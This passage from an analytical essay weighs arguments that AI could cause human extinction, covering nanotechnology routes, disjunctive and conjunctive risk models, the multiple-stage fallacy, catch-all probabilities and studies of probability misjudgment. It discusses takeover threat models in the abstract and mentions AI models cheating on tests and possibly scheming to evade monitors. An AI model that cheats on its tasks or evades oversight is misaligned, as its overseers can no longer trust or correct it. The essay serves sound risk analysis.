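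If Ball is right, Yudkowsky's lower bound would fall, and he should become less confident that an AI could quickly free itself from human infrastructure. He would not have to give up the extinction argument, and Ball does not claim otherwise. Ball bases his conclusion that extinction is highly unlikely on all the obstacles together. He gives a general reason to doubt sudden leaps in technology but does not examine nanotechnology in detail, so the nanotechnology example should lose credibility only to the extent that this general reason is convincing.

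### Diamond, bone and "highly disjunctive"

A more technical critic did examine the details. Yudkowsky had argued that living things are weak compared with what an engineer could build, because weak forces like "static cling" hold their molecules together, while the bonds between atoms in diamond are much stronger. He thought evolution did not produce the better materials because it can only reach designs through small changes that are each useful at the time. The difference in strength matters to his example because machines much stronger than living cells could overpower them.

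The blogger bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, replied that Yudkowsky was confusing the strength of a molecule with the strength of a large object. Most materials break at flaws, long before they reach the theoretical strength of their bonds. Weight for weight, a large diamond is not necessarily harder to pull apart than strong wood, and spider silk can have a higher tensile strength than the same volume of steel. Diamond bones would also be hard to evolve, because growing diamond takes extreme conditions that nothing microscopic can contain. The ingredients of bone, by contrast, dissolve in water, so proteins can carry them to where the body needs them.

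Several readers argued about the chemistry on its merits. One had thought that enzymes might be able to build diamond, but conceded the point when bhauth explained the difficulty. Another answered that nanotechnology could arrange materials finely enough to approach their theoretical strength, as spider silk does, and that bond strength would then matter, as Yudkowsky had said. A third called the discussion a tangent from the real claim, that designed nanotechnology could be far more impressive than biology. Someone replied that being more impressive would not necessarily make it deadly, since humans already make very strong materials and this has not given them a weapon that kills everyone.

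Then a reader asked how much nanotechnology mattered to the risk from AI. Someone who had not been defending Yudkowsky's chemistry answered that the case for extinction risk "doesn't require nanotech", because AI takeover is "a highly disjunctive claim", meaning that it could happen in many ways and only one of them has to work. This directly answered the reader's question, though out of context it looks like a retreat from bhauth's objection.

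The same commenter took Yudkowsky's example as a lower bound on how fast a superintelligence could build its own infrastructure. The commenter added that such scenarios might happen sooner and be harder to see coming, so they matter when deciding what regulations to ask for.

Another reader called the idea that an AI could use nanotechnology to do without the world's supply chains "exactly the assertion people are asking for evidence of". This reader also thought that preventing a sudden takeover and preventing humans from gradually becoming irrelevant would require almost entirely different measures, although people call both dangers by the same name.

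The extinction argument doesn't require nanotechnology, but the claim that extinction could come suddenly, with little warning, relies on it or on something equally fast. If bhauth is right, that claim loses some of its support, but not all, because bhauth showed that Yudkowsky had given bad reasons for thinking that biology is weak, not that dangerous nanotechnology is impossible. Someone who wants an immediate ban because extinction could come without warning should become less sure, but someone who expects AI to wait until robots run the economy can accept everything bhauth says about diamond and hardly change their estimate of extinction.

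No one person makes all the moves of a motte-and-bailey in either exchange. Yudkowsky advanced the bold claim and defended it, and other people said that the argument didn't need it. People who agree about the conclusion can have different reasons for it, though a reader who follows both exchanges may well feel that the proponents have dodged. Critics can fairly ask each proponent which reasons are theirs, but it is unfair to hold one to an example that only another relied on.

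### An endless supply of arguments

The blogger 1a3orn's essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom* is about a problem for critics, who may rebut one argument after another and start to wonder whether there will always be more. SE Gyges writes in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that the essay makes a good case that "just having a lot of arguments is no merit". Gyges adds that people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because it is "a compelling meme" than because of any particular argument.

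The point about numbers is sound as far as it goes. What matters is how much more likely a large stock of arguments would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

strength of the evidence = P(many arguments | claim true) / P(many arguments | claim false)

Intelligent people have been defending the extinction argument in writing for more than twenty years. They would probably have produced many arguments by now even if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the number of arguments alone is weak evidence. Multiple arguments count for more when they rest on separate pieces of evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. For example, a scan and a blood test that point to the same disease are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because a healthy patient would seldom test positive on both.

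*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, whose author puts the chance of doom at 2% to 20%, makes a similar complaint about lists. It uses "bad" for arguments that are long series of claims, mostly without evidence, and calls Yudkowsky's 2022 list "almost the canonical example" because Yudkowsky makes no attempt to organize it into a single argument. Yudkowsky himself introduced it as "a poorly organized list of individual rants". Without that organization, a critic who refutes one item cannot tell whether the conclusion depended on it. A commenter on Gyges's LessWrong post made the complaint more broadly, saying that critics have to construct the case for doom themselves because no proponent has stated all their assumptions.

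Gyges also applies a rule much like the one about rebutted examples. Before 2022, proponents often worried that an AI in somebody's basement might improve itself so fast that it overtook all of human society. Today's AI needs far more computing power and electricity than a basement could supply. Gyges correctly says that anyone who believed in doom partly because of the basement scenario should now think doom less likely.

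Because the proponents have not changed their position, Gyges also infers that it was never based on evidence and that "the goalposts will always move". This does not follow, since a proponent's overall confidence can stay the same if one reason gets weaker while another gets stronger. AI has improved very quickly since 2022, which makes step one of the extinction argument easier to believe. One LessWrong commenter agreed that the standard scenario was no longer a brain in a basement and was now closer to *AI 2027*, in which large companies race each other, and pointed out that one of its two endings is still doom. That commenter had changed the example in response to evidence, as a critic should want. But *AI 2027* needs its own support, because people's earlier confidence in the basement scenario does not carry over to it.

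In another exchange under the post, one commenter said that most "doomers" think doom is likely but would agree it is not inevitable. Someone else objected that Gyges had been arguing against near-certain extinction, and that retreating to possible extinction did not answer those arguments. Both have a point, because Gyges's arguments can refute the claim that extinction is nearly certain without refuting the claim that it is likely.

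Writers can avoid such quarrels by saying in advance which rebuttals would matter. Gyges tried to include only arguments whose failure would considerably strengthen the case for inevitable doom, and called the one about electricity the weakest. Gyges says that if future computers or algorithms are much more efficient, people will have to worry again about an AI that improves itself quickly.

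## The reply that many routes make the argument disjunctive

One reply is that AI takeover is "highly disjunctive", meaning that it could happen by many routes. Even if each route is unlikely, the chance that at least one leads to takeover can be high. Similarly, some house in a city will almost certainly catch fire this year, even though any given house probably won't. Whether this helps the extinction argument depends on how the routes are related.

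Say that a route "works" if it takes the AI through both step three and step four, so that everyone dies. If the routes are independent, learning whether one works tells us nothing about the rest, and the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one works is about 41%. If a critic decisively rebuts one route, the chance that at least one of the other four works is still about 34%, so the rebuttal removes about a sixth of the risk.

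Now suppose that all five routes need the same thing to happen first, such as the AI going unnoticed for months, and that this is 20% likely. Given that it happens, each route works half the time. Each route still has a 10% chance overall (0.2 × 0.5), so a list of the routes and their probabilities would look exactly as it did before. But the total is much lower:

P(at least one works) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.19

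| | Independent routes, 10% each | Routes that share a 20% precondition, 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Five routes | 41% | 19.4% |
| A critic rebuts one | 34% | 18.75% |
| A proponent adds five more | 65% | 19.98% |
| A critic halves the precondition's probability | (no precondition) | 9.7% |

When all the routes share a precondition, a critic who rebuts one route hardly changes the total probability, but one who halves the precondition's probability also halves the total. Each route that proponents add brings the total a little closer to 20%, the precondition's probability, but no number of routes can raise it above that.

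A route that avoids the precondition adds much more to the total probability. If the fifth route has the same 10% chance but does not need secrecy, the total rises to about 27%. So one route that would fail for a different reason helps a proponent more than a long list of routes with the same weak point.

Real routes are also unequal. If one has a 30% chance and four others have 2% each, the total is about 35%, but it falls to 8% without the strongest. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith raised this possibility with Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wrote that nanotechnology and biotechnology often seem "uniquely scary", and that without them the stories of AI gaining a decisive advantage "get harder to tell", especially if the AI cannot hack anything it likes. Soares thought the named routes were easily enough to support the argument. If Carlsmith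 is right, though, rebutting the nanotechnology and biotechnology routes would weaken the argument far more than rebutting any two others.

### What every route might need

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe six conditions that bear on whether an AI acting on its own could cause a catastrophe of this size: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They warn against treating these as a universal checklist. One action may do lasting damage even if someone switches the AI off afterward, and an AI without direct access to the outside world can still influence people who act on what it tells them. This matters when estimating the total probability of catastrophe, because a condition limits that total only if every route requires it.

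Some conditions look harder for any route to avoid. The AI has to go unnoticed, or else act too fast or from too strong a position for anyone to stop it. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a reason to doubt that it would go unnoticed. He argues that when current AI models misbehave, their misbehavior is still related to the task. A model may cheat on a test it was told to pass, but it does not secretly pursue an unrelated goal. He infers that one model can monitor another without the two colluding, and that adding monitors makes detection more likely. If that remains true of much more capable AI, every route that needs secrecy becomes less likely. Barak does not rule out that scheming will emerge later.

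The AI also needs physical means, which could be laboratories, factories, weapons or people willing to work for it. Dean Ball's objection that intelligence cannot replace slow experiments is strongest here. It counts against every route that depends on new technology, whereas bhauth's argument from chemistry counts against only one. But an AI might get help by paying, deceiving or threatening people, and some routes use weapons that already exist.

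An AI trying to kill us would probably have to overcome other AIs as well. Barak suggests that if intelligence grows with computing power, and people with good intentions control most of it and use it wisely, defenders will have the advantage in many contests with attackers. This would make every route less likely to succeed, though by different amounts, because early warning helps more against a pathogen than against missiles already in flight.

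Finally, every route has to leave no survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that populations are scattered and live in different circumstances, so an extinction argument has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. A pandemic and a nuclear war would spare different people, so the routes do not all depend on a single event here. Still, the RAND hypothesis that humans are too hard to wipe out counts against all the routes together. A proponent can reply that an AI that had already defeated every government could take its time killing the survivors.

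Nobody has measured the probability of any of these conditions, and the 20% in the example is invented. Two people who agree about every route can still disagree greatly about the total probability if they disagree about the shared precondition. Someone who believes that a superintelligence could almost certainly hide, recruit help and outmatch its rivals might put that precondition at 99%, and five routes that each work half the time would then give a total of 96%.

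### Many ways to kill and many ways to fail

Proponents also use "disjunctive" for a different claim, that there are many ways society could fail to prevent the disaster. The two claims are easy to confuse, but this one does not show that there is a disaster to prevent. Similarly, a hospital might misread a scan, run out of a drug or lose a file, but those possible mistakes do not show that a patient has a fatal disease.

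Soares made the argument about prevention in a 2022 post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in every area.) People kept telling him that he seemed to think catastrophe required an unlikely course of events. He thinks survival does, and he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

His model lists things that have to go right, in three groups. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI to make things safe. For instance, a leading developer needs enough time, which probably means either that no competitor is close behind or that all the competitors are cautious. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, and they have to see every lethal difficulty far enough ahead to deal with it. The organisation that builds the AI also has to behave well, which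 includes telling real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and not leaking the technology. If survival needs all of this, then any one failure is enough for ruin:

P(ruin) = 1 − P(everything on the list goes right)

Soares concedes that the items are not strictly separate, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. He also grants that they are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. This correlation can greatly change the estimated chance of survival. Suppose humanity must clear ten hurdles to survive and has a 30% chance of becoming competent, and that a competent humanity clears each hurdle 95% of the time while an incompetent one clears none. Humanity then has a 28.5% chance of clearing any given hurdle. Treating the hurdles as independent would put survival at about four in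 a million, but the correct figure is 0.3 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 18%.

Soares accepts this consequence, writing that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. He names this as the one variable that could defeat his whole argument, and most participants in the dispute have not named one. His evidence that humanity is not competent includes the US government's response to COVID, such as its ban on private testing. One forum reader objected that the relevant part of the government would be the Department of Defense, which seemed much more capable.

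The same reader complained that the post states what Soares believes but offers few mechanisms, pathways or counterarguments, so readers can judge it only by intuition. That is a fair criticism of a post that asserts 90%, although Soares does call it a toy model. The criticism also applies to other authors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that warnings of extinction are mostly made in "comparatively vague and a priori terms", without clear causal steps from today's AI to catastrophe.

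A commenter under Soares's post found a more specific gap. The model relies on the unstated premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Nearly everything on Soares's list concerns whether people will build an AI with bad goals and let it loose. If no route to killing everyone works, humanity could fail at every hurdle on the list and still survive. So the post cannot answer Marcus's question about how the machines would win a war, and anyone who cites it in reply to a rebuttal of one route has changed the subject.

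Even on prevention, calling ruin disjunctive does not settle how likely it is. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* agrees with Soares that there are many paths to disaster and few to safety, but concedes that this alone is no "knock-down argument". NASA, for example, usually launches rockets successfully, although many things have to go right at once. But NASA could learn from rockets that blew up, and whether humanity would get to learn from failures with AI is disputed.

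### What is on the lists of scenarios

Kaj Sotala made a more systematic case in a 2018 paper, which he summarised in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. He thought proponents relied too much on one story, in which a single AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Critics could correctly object that such a specific story has many "burdensome details". So he broke it into components and listed alternatives for each. For example, an AI might not need to be superintelligent if it had one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. It might not need to escape either, because its owners could release it for profit, or follow its advice so faithfully that it was in charge anyway.

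Any scenario takes one option from each heading. Counting only the broad options, Sotala gives two levels of advantage over humanity, four sources of capability, three ways of becoming autonomous, and a choice between one AI and several. That makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations. These combinations share parts, so they are not 48 independent chances of disaster. If no AI ever becomes autonomous in any of the three ways, none of the 48 can happen.

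Sotala was also counting something broader than extinction. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might cause ten million or more deaths, and none of his four example scenarios explicitly ends with everyone dead. In one, AIs attack early because rivals might overtake them, and people contain them only after terrible damage has been done.

The same is true of more recent lists. Barak describes five families of ways the arrival of very capable AI could go badly: people misusing it, people losing control of it, a few people gaining too much power, a worldwide shift toward authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many factors combine. Only loss of control closely matches the extinction argument. The families can overlap, so nobody can simply add their probabilities. Barak guesses that if things do go badly, the cause will be the hot mess.

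Barak's list does support Soares on one point. Society can't simply deal with disasters one at a time when a precaution against one makes another more likely. For example, restricting access to powerful AI may help prevent misuse but make it easier for a few people to take control, while distributing AI widely may do the reverse.

Critch wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mainly to address "the ever-present 'but how?' questions" in debates about AI policy. The paper covers scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, but it classifies them by who is responsible. When the killing is intentional, the responsible party may be a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. The extinction argument describes only the last of these. The others might be just as deadly, but they cannot make up for a weak case that an AI would kill everyone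 for reasons of its own.

### Extinction as a chain

MIRI quotes Jack Rabuck, who listened to a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky and noticed that he and the interviewer started from opposite assumptions. The interviewer seemed to think extinction required many steps, so that preventing any one of them would save us, whereas Yudkowsky thought survival required many steps, any one of which could fail and doom us.

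Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the best-known version of the interviewer's picture. His argument has six premises, and he estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands power, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use it.
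3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would do so but still looks attractive to use.
4. Some of it does seek power, and causes more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

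Carlsmith's estimate for the whole argument was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Humans could lose power permanently and stay alive, so extinction on this path should be even less likely. He doubts that premise five follows easily from premise four. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or ban some kinds of AI, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to use less nuclear power. But he says these corrections could fail if AI improves too quickly or if those who are cautious lose out to competitors.

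A computational physicist who writes on an online forum argues that extinction requires only two conditions, which are that an AI wants to kill everyone and that it is able to. The physicist calls this the "bullseye framework". An AI that wants to kill everyone but can't gives the world a "warning shot". The physicist points out that the eight billion humans already alive are general intelligences that could not conquer the world.

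This comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies are aiming at greater capability. As one commenter replied, the skills needed to run a multinational corporation overlap considerably with those needed to take control of the world. When somebody is aiming at a target, its size is a poor guide to the odds of hitting it. The same point weakens Soares's remark that ruin fills most of the space of outcomes, since developers are trying to avoid ruin.

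The physicist has a better argument about what happens after a failed attempt. Another commenter objected that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will simply build a more capable one. The physicist answered that if an AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, new laws, research and security would follow, and the next AI would face a harder task. If defences improve faster than AI does, no AI will ever succeed. Better defences would make many routes less likely at once, but the argument assumes that the first serious attempt fails.

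### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks long chains mislead people. During the 2016 US primaries he wrote *The multiple stage fallacy* about a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would need to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each about a 50% chance, which makes less than 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

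Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. First, people don't revise the later probabilities enough, or at all, assuming the earlier stages have happened. If Trump has won four stages, he was a stronger candidate than Silver believed. Likewise, if AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage against everyone's wishes, humans are probably worse at controlling it than we had hoped, and premise five should look more likely than it does today. Second, people overlook other ways of reaching the same result. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump never faced Silver's sixth stage, because he won enough delegates in the fifth. Third, people avoid estimates close to 100%, so anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages; ten stages at 70% each give a total probability of less than 3%.

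Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith. For a version of the argument with only three premises, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith still put that version at about 5%. The forecaster Eli Lifland kept all six premises and got 30% in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He also argued that asking how likely we are to reach a stable, safe state would give higher estimates of risk, because it reminds people how many different developers have to behave well. A chain of premises therefore need not produce a small number. Shortening the chain also left Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates far apart, so most of their disagreement must be about AI.

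Multiplying the probabilities of several stages gives the probability that all of them happen, as long as each probability takes the earlier stages into account. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds of reviving frozen bodies an "egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had taken the earlier stages into account, and that he had left out alternative paths because he thought one path was by far the most likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. In a reply to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith wrote that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires.

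*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that disjunctions can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, but each sounds like 5%. The true chance of at least one happening is about 18%, but the estimate would be about 40%. The post says that people rarely do this calculation openly. They just say that the case is disjunctive, so the overestimate goes unstated.

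Soares's kind of argument may have the same fault as Silver's. In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a pessimist called Doomimir says that two dozen things might change once humans can no longer correct an AI, and that humans will not solve every resulting problem on the first try. His opponent Simplicia asks whether this is the same reasoning he has derided elsewhere. It is if he gives each problem a middling chance of being solved and multiplies those chances together. Soares partly answers this objection by admitting that the hurdles are correlated, but his estimate then depends much more on one judgment about human competence than on the length of his list.

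### A disjunction inside a conjunction

An argument can have both conjunctive and disjunctive parts. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* treats Carlsmith's and Soares's models as simplifications, since real disasters can combine the two structures. Engineers draw such combinations as fault trees, diagrams that show which failures are enough on their own and which must occur together. Barrett and Baum (2016) applied this method to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*.

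The extinction argument has the same mixed form:

P(extinction) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(precondition | 1, 2) × P(some route works | precondition, 1, 2)

A longer list of routes raises only the last factor. Suppose step one has a probability of 0.8 and step two 0.5, with the earlier figures of 0.2 for the precondition and 0.97 for the five routes. The product is a little under 8%, and no number of additional routes could raise it above 8%. For an estimate to exceed 90%, every factor must exceed 90%, so more routes do little to support it. At lower estimates, having several good routes may make the risk serious rather than negligible.

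The formula is too simple if different routes need different things. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lays out a case with three parts that must all hold: superhuman AI systems have goals, those goals are bad, and the systems can take control of the future. The third part holds if AI either destroys humanity rapidly or gradually accumulates power and resources. A rapid attack would probably need secrecy, while a gradual takeover, like the one in the tiger cub story, would need people to spend years handing over power or failing to stop AI from gaining it. Since no obvious single obstacle blocks both, these two routes strengthen the argument more than two weapons that an AI would have to prepare in the same secret way.

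The gradual path still needs its own evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios in which humans gradually lose power, and judges them rather unlikely because they neglect how technology is embedded in society. Even a complete loss of power would not by itself kill people, so a proponent who relies on the gradual path to reach extinction still has to explain what would.

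## How much probability unnamed methods deserve

Even if a critic rebutted every proposed route to extinction, a proponent could still answer that a superintelligence would find another way. Philosophers call a possibility like "some other method nobody has named" a catch-all. A list of routes needs one because nobody can be sure the list is complete, but estimating the catch-all's probability is much harder than justifying its inclusion.

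As before, a method "works" if it takes the AI through both step three and step four. Then

P(some method works) = P(a listed one works) + P(no listed one works) × P(an unlisted one works | no listed one works)

Suppose the listed routes together have a 10% chance of working and the last factor is 5%, which makes the total 14.5%. If a critic then shows that none of the listed routes could work, the total falls to 5%, all of it from unlisted methods. Anyone who accepts the critic's rebuttals and still puts extinction at 90% has to give unlisted methods at least a 90% chance, even if steps one and two of the extinction argument are certain.

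People can sometimes measure the probability of a catch-all. If a garage counts its cars and finds that one in twenty has a fault its manual doesn't mention, 5% is a good estimate of the chance that the next car will have one. Nobody has a record like this for human extinction.

### Why "something else" has no obvious probability

In a 1970 essay on scientific inference, the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all hypothesis that none of the proposed theories is true. Scientists compare the theories they have thought of, but the truth may be one they haven't. If they divide all the probability among the known theories, they give every unknown theory a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. They can avoid this by assigning some probability to the catch-all.

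The main objection is that nobody can work out what the catch-all predicts. Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash, and a doctor wants to compare measles with the possibility of a disease that isn't on the doctor's list:

new odds = old odds × P(symptoms | measles) / P(symptoms | an unlisted disease)

The doctor can estimate the top of the fraction, because many measles patients have had these symptoms. But an unlisted disease might cause any symptoms, so the doctor has nothing to calculate the bottom from.

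The claim that some unnamed method could kill everyone has the same defect. It is compatible with a history full of near misses and with a history that has none, so history hardly tests it. But the method would still have to leave no survivors, and any precondition shared by all methods limits the unnamed ones too. A critic can therefore argue against unnamed methods without listing them, but has to show that they all share the precondition.

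The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn give the catch-all a set of probabilities instead of a single number. If the listed routes have a 10% chance and the last factor in the first formula could be anything from 1% to 60%, the total is between 11% and 64%. This range reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to be much help to a government deciding whether to halt AI development.

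Wenmackers and Romeijn also say that a newly proposed theory should take its probability from the old catch-all, leaving a smaller catch-all behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* uses the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors had previously counted under "some other cause" and now list separately. Similarly, someone who had already allowed for unknown routes to extinction should move some of that probability to a newly proposed route, and raise their total only if the route is more likely to work than they had allowed for. A proponent who adds each new route without shrinking the catch-all is counting the same danger twice.

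The philosopher Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* gives a reason to reserve a large share of probability for unnamed methods. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of others that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists adopted. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, for instance, each proposed a theory of heredity without considering the kinds of theory that eventually replaced theirs. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing such "unconceived alternatives" too.

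The usual objection to Kyle Stanford's argument is that scientists are now far more numerous and better equipped, so they have searched the possibilities more thoroughly than Darwin could. This objection is weaker for AI, since far fewer people have looked for ways an AI could kill everyone than have studied heredity. But the comparison with heredity is flawed, because heredity must have some true explanation, while there may be no method of killing everyone. People can fail to think of defences as well as weapons. Stanford's argument is a good reason not to treat a failed search as proof that no method exists, but it is not a reason to think that one probably does.

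### People underestimate what a list leaves out

If nobody can calculate the catch-all's probability, people have to judge it by intuition, and psychologists have studied how well they do this. Yudkowsky (2008) brought much of this kind of research into the debate about extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He wrote that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen, and he described human extinction as a "disjunctive event" that could result from any of the known dangers "or some other cause which none of us foresaw".

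He also gave the Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of experts leaving something out. The physicists expected an explosion of four to eight megatons, but it reached fifteen because they had not considered one of the reactions that took place. At least one person died from the wider fallout.

An older experiment tests more directly how people judge "something else". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), having first published it two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree for cars that won't start, with six kinds of cause, such as battery trouble and mischief, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a tree with three of the six causes missing. The instructions told both groups that the named categories "probably don't cover all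 possibilities".

Students who saw the shorter trees should have moved the missing causes' share to "other". They moved only a small part of it:

| Group | Causes removed | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
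| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, but those in the first group with a shorter tree blamed it for 43%. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but still gave "other" only half the share it should have had.

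Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people underestimated the missing problems mainly because they had trouble bringing them to mind. Some of the problems could also have fitted more than one category, which made the underestimate worse. Russo and Kolzow also tested whether people had trusted the diagram to include everything important. They varied how credible it seemed and found that credibility explained none of the underestimate.

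A sceptic who considers pathogens, nuclear war and nanotechnology, rejects all three and feels that little else is left may be making the students' mistake. The students were dividing up failures that had already happened, so every failure had a cause, whereas an AI might have no method at all. But in a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shorter tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Leaving causes off a list can therefore lower people's estimate of the whole danger as well as of "other".

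The error is probably not the same size for AI as it was for cars. Slovic and colleagues removed some of the most common causes of failure, including the battery. But proponents of the extinction argument usually name the routes they find most convincing, so the unnamed ones may well be weaker on average. The psychologists also knew how much "other" should have received only because another group had seen the full tree, and nobody has a full tree for extinction.

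Even if the error were as large here, it would not justify giving unnamed methods a high probability. The students and mechanics gave "other" between a third and a half of the probability it should have had, so a sceptic who puts unnamed methods at 1% and makes the same mistake should raise the figure to 2% or 3%. That would be a serious risk, and far above Ng's one in 10 million, but nowhere near 90%.

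### Named parts and vivid details raise estimates

Other experiments suggest that proponents' lists and stories can push estimates too high. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that the probability people give an event depends on how it is described. Naming the parts of a category, which they call unpacking, usually raises the total probability people give it. For example, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

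Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect in doctors. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probability of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50% on average. The others were given three more diagnoses as well. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

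The higher figure is not necessarily the mistake, because the longer list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked. But a second test clearly produced overestimates. It concerned a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each of 52 experienced physicians judged one of four outcomes:

- He dies in hospital (14% on average).
- He leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%).
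- He lives for between one and ten years (55%).
- He lives for more than ten years (69%).

He can have only one of these outcomes, but the averages add up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

Redelmeier and colleagues say the effect also appears when people know that chance decided which outcome they would judge, which counts against the explanation that people take a question about an outcome as a hint that it is likely. In one such study, people used the last digit of their phone number to pick a family size, then estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. Their estimates for the different family sizes still added up to more than 100%.

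The same thing could easily happen with AI. If people separately judge how likely AI is to kill everyone through pathogens, nuclear war, nanotechnology and "something else", the total will probably be higher than if they make a single estimate for all routes. Some of the increase may be reasonable, because the list may include a route they hadn't thought of. But the experiments give good reason to distrust a total reached by judging a long list of routes one at a time.

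Unpacking survival should have the opposite effect. An AI might never want to harm anyone, another AI might stop it, people might notice in time, or some people might survive the attack. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, and the same advice suits this dispute. A proponent who sets five detailed routes to extinction against the single word "survival" is likely to overestimate the risk, and a critic who lists ten obstacles but mentions only "some AI plot" is likely to underestimate it. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked half of a group of medical students how likely the heart patient was to survive his hospital stay, and the other half how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%, so asking about death does not by itself inflate the answer.

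The psychologist Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors found that naming parts of a category can also lower people's estimate of its probability, if those parts are atypical. A proponent who uses nanotechnology as an example might therefore make extinction seem less likely to an audience that finds nanotechnology far-fetched.

Adding detail to a single story can mislead people even more plainly. A conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts:

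P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge a specific possibility to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. They described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

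The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the first answer to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" and asked other students to rate how likely each answer was. Even then, 57% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake in a similar test.

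The effect also appears in forecasts. In the flood experiment described earlier, the average estimates were 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake. Tversky and Kahneman then tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%, while the other put the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%.

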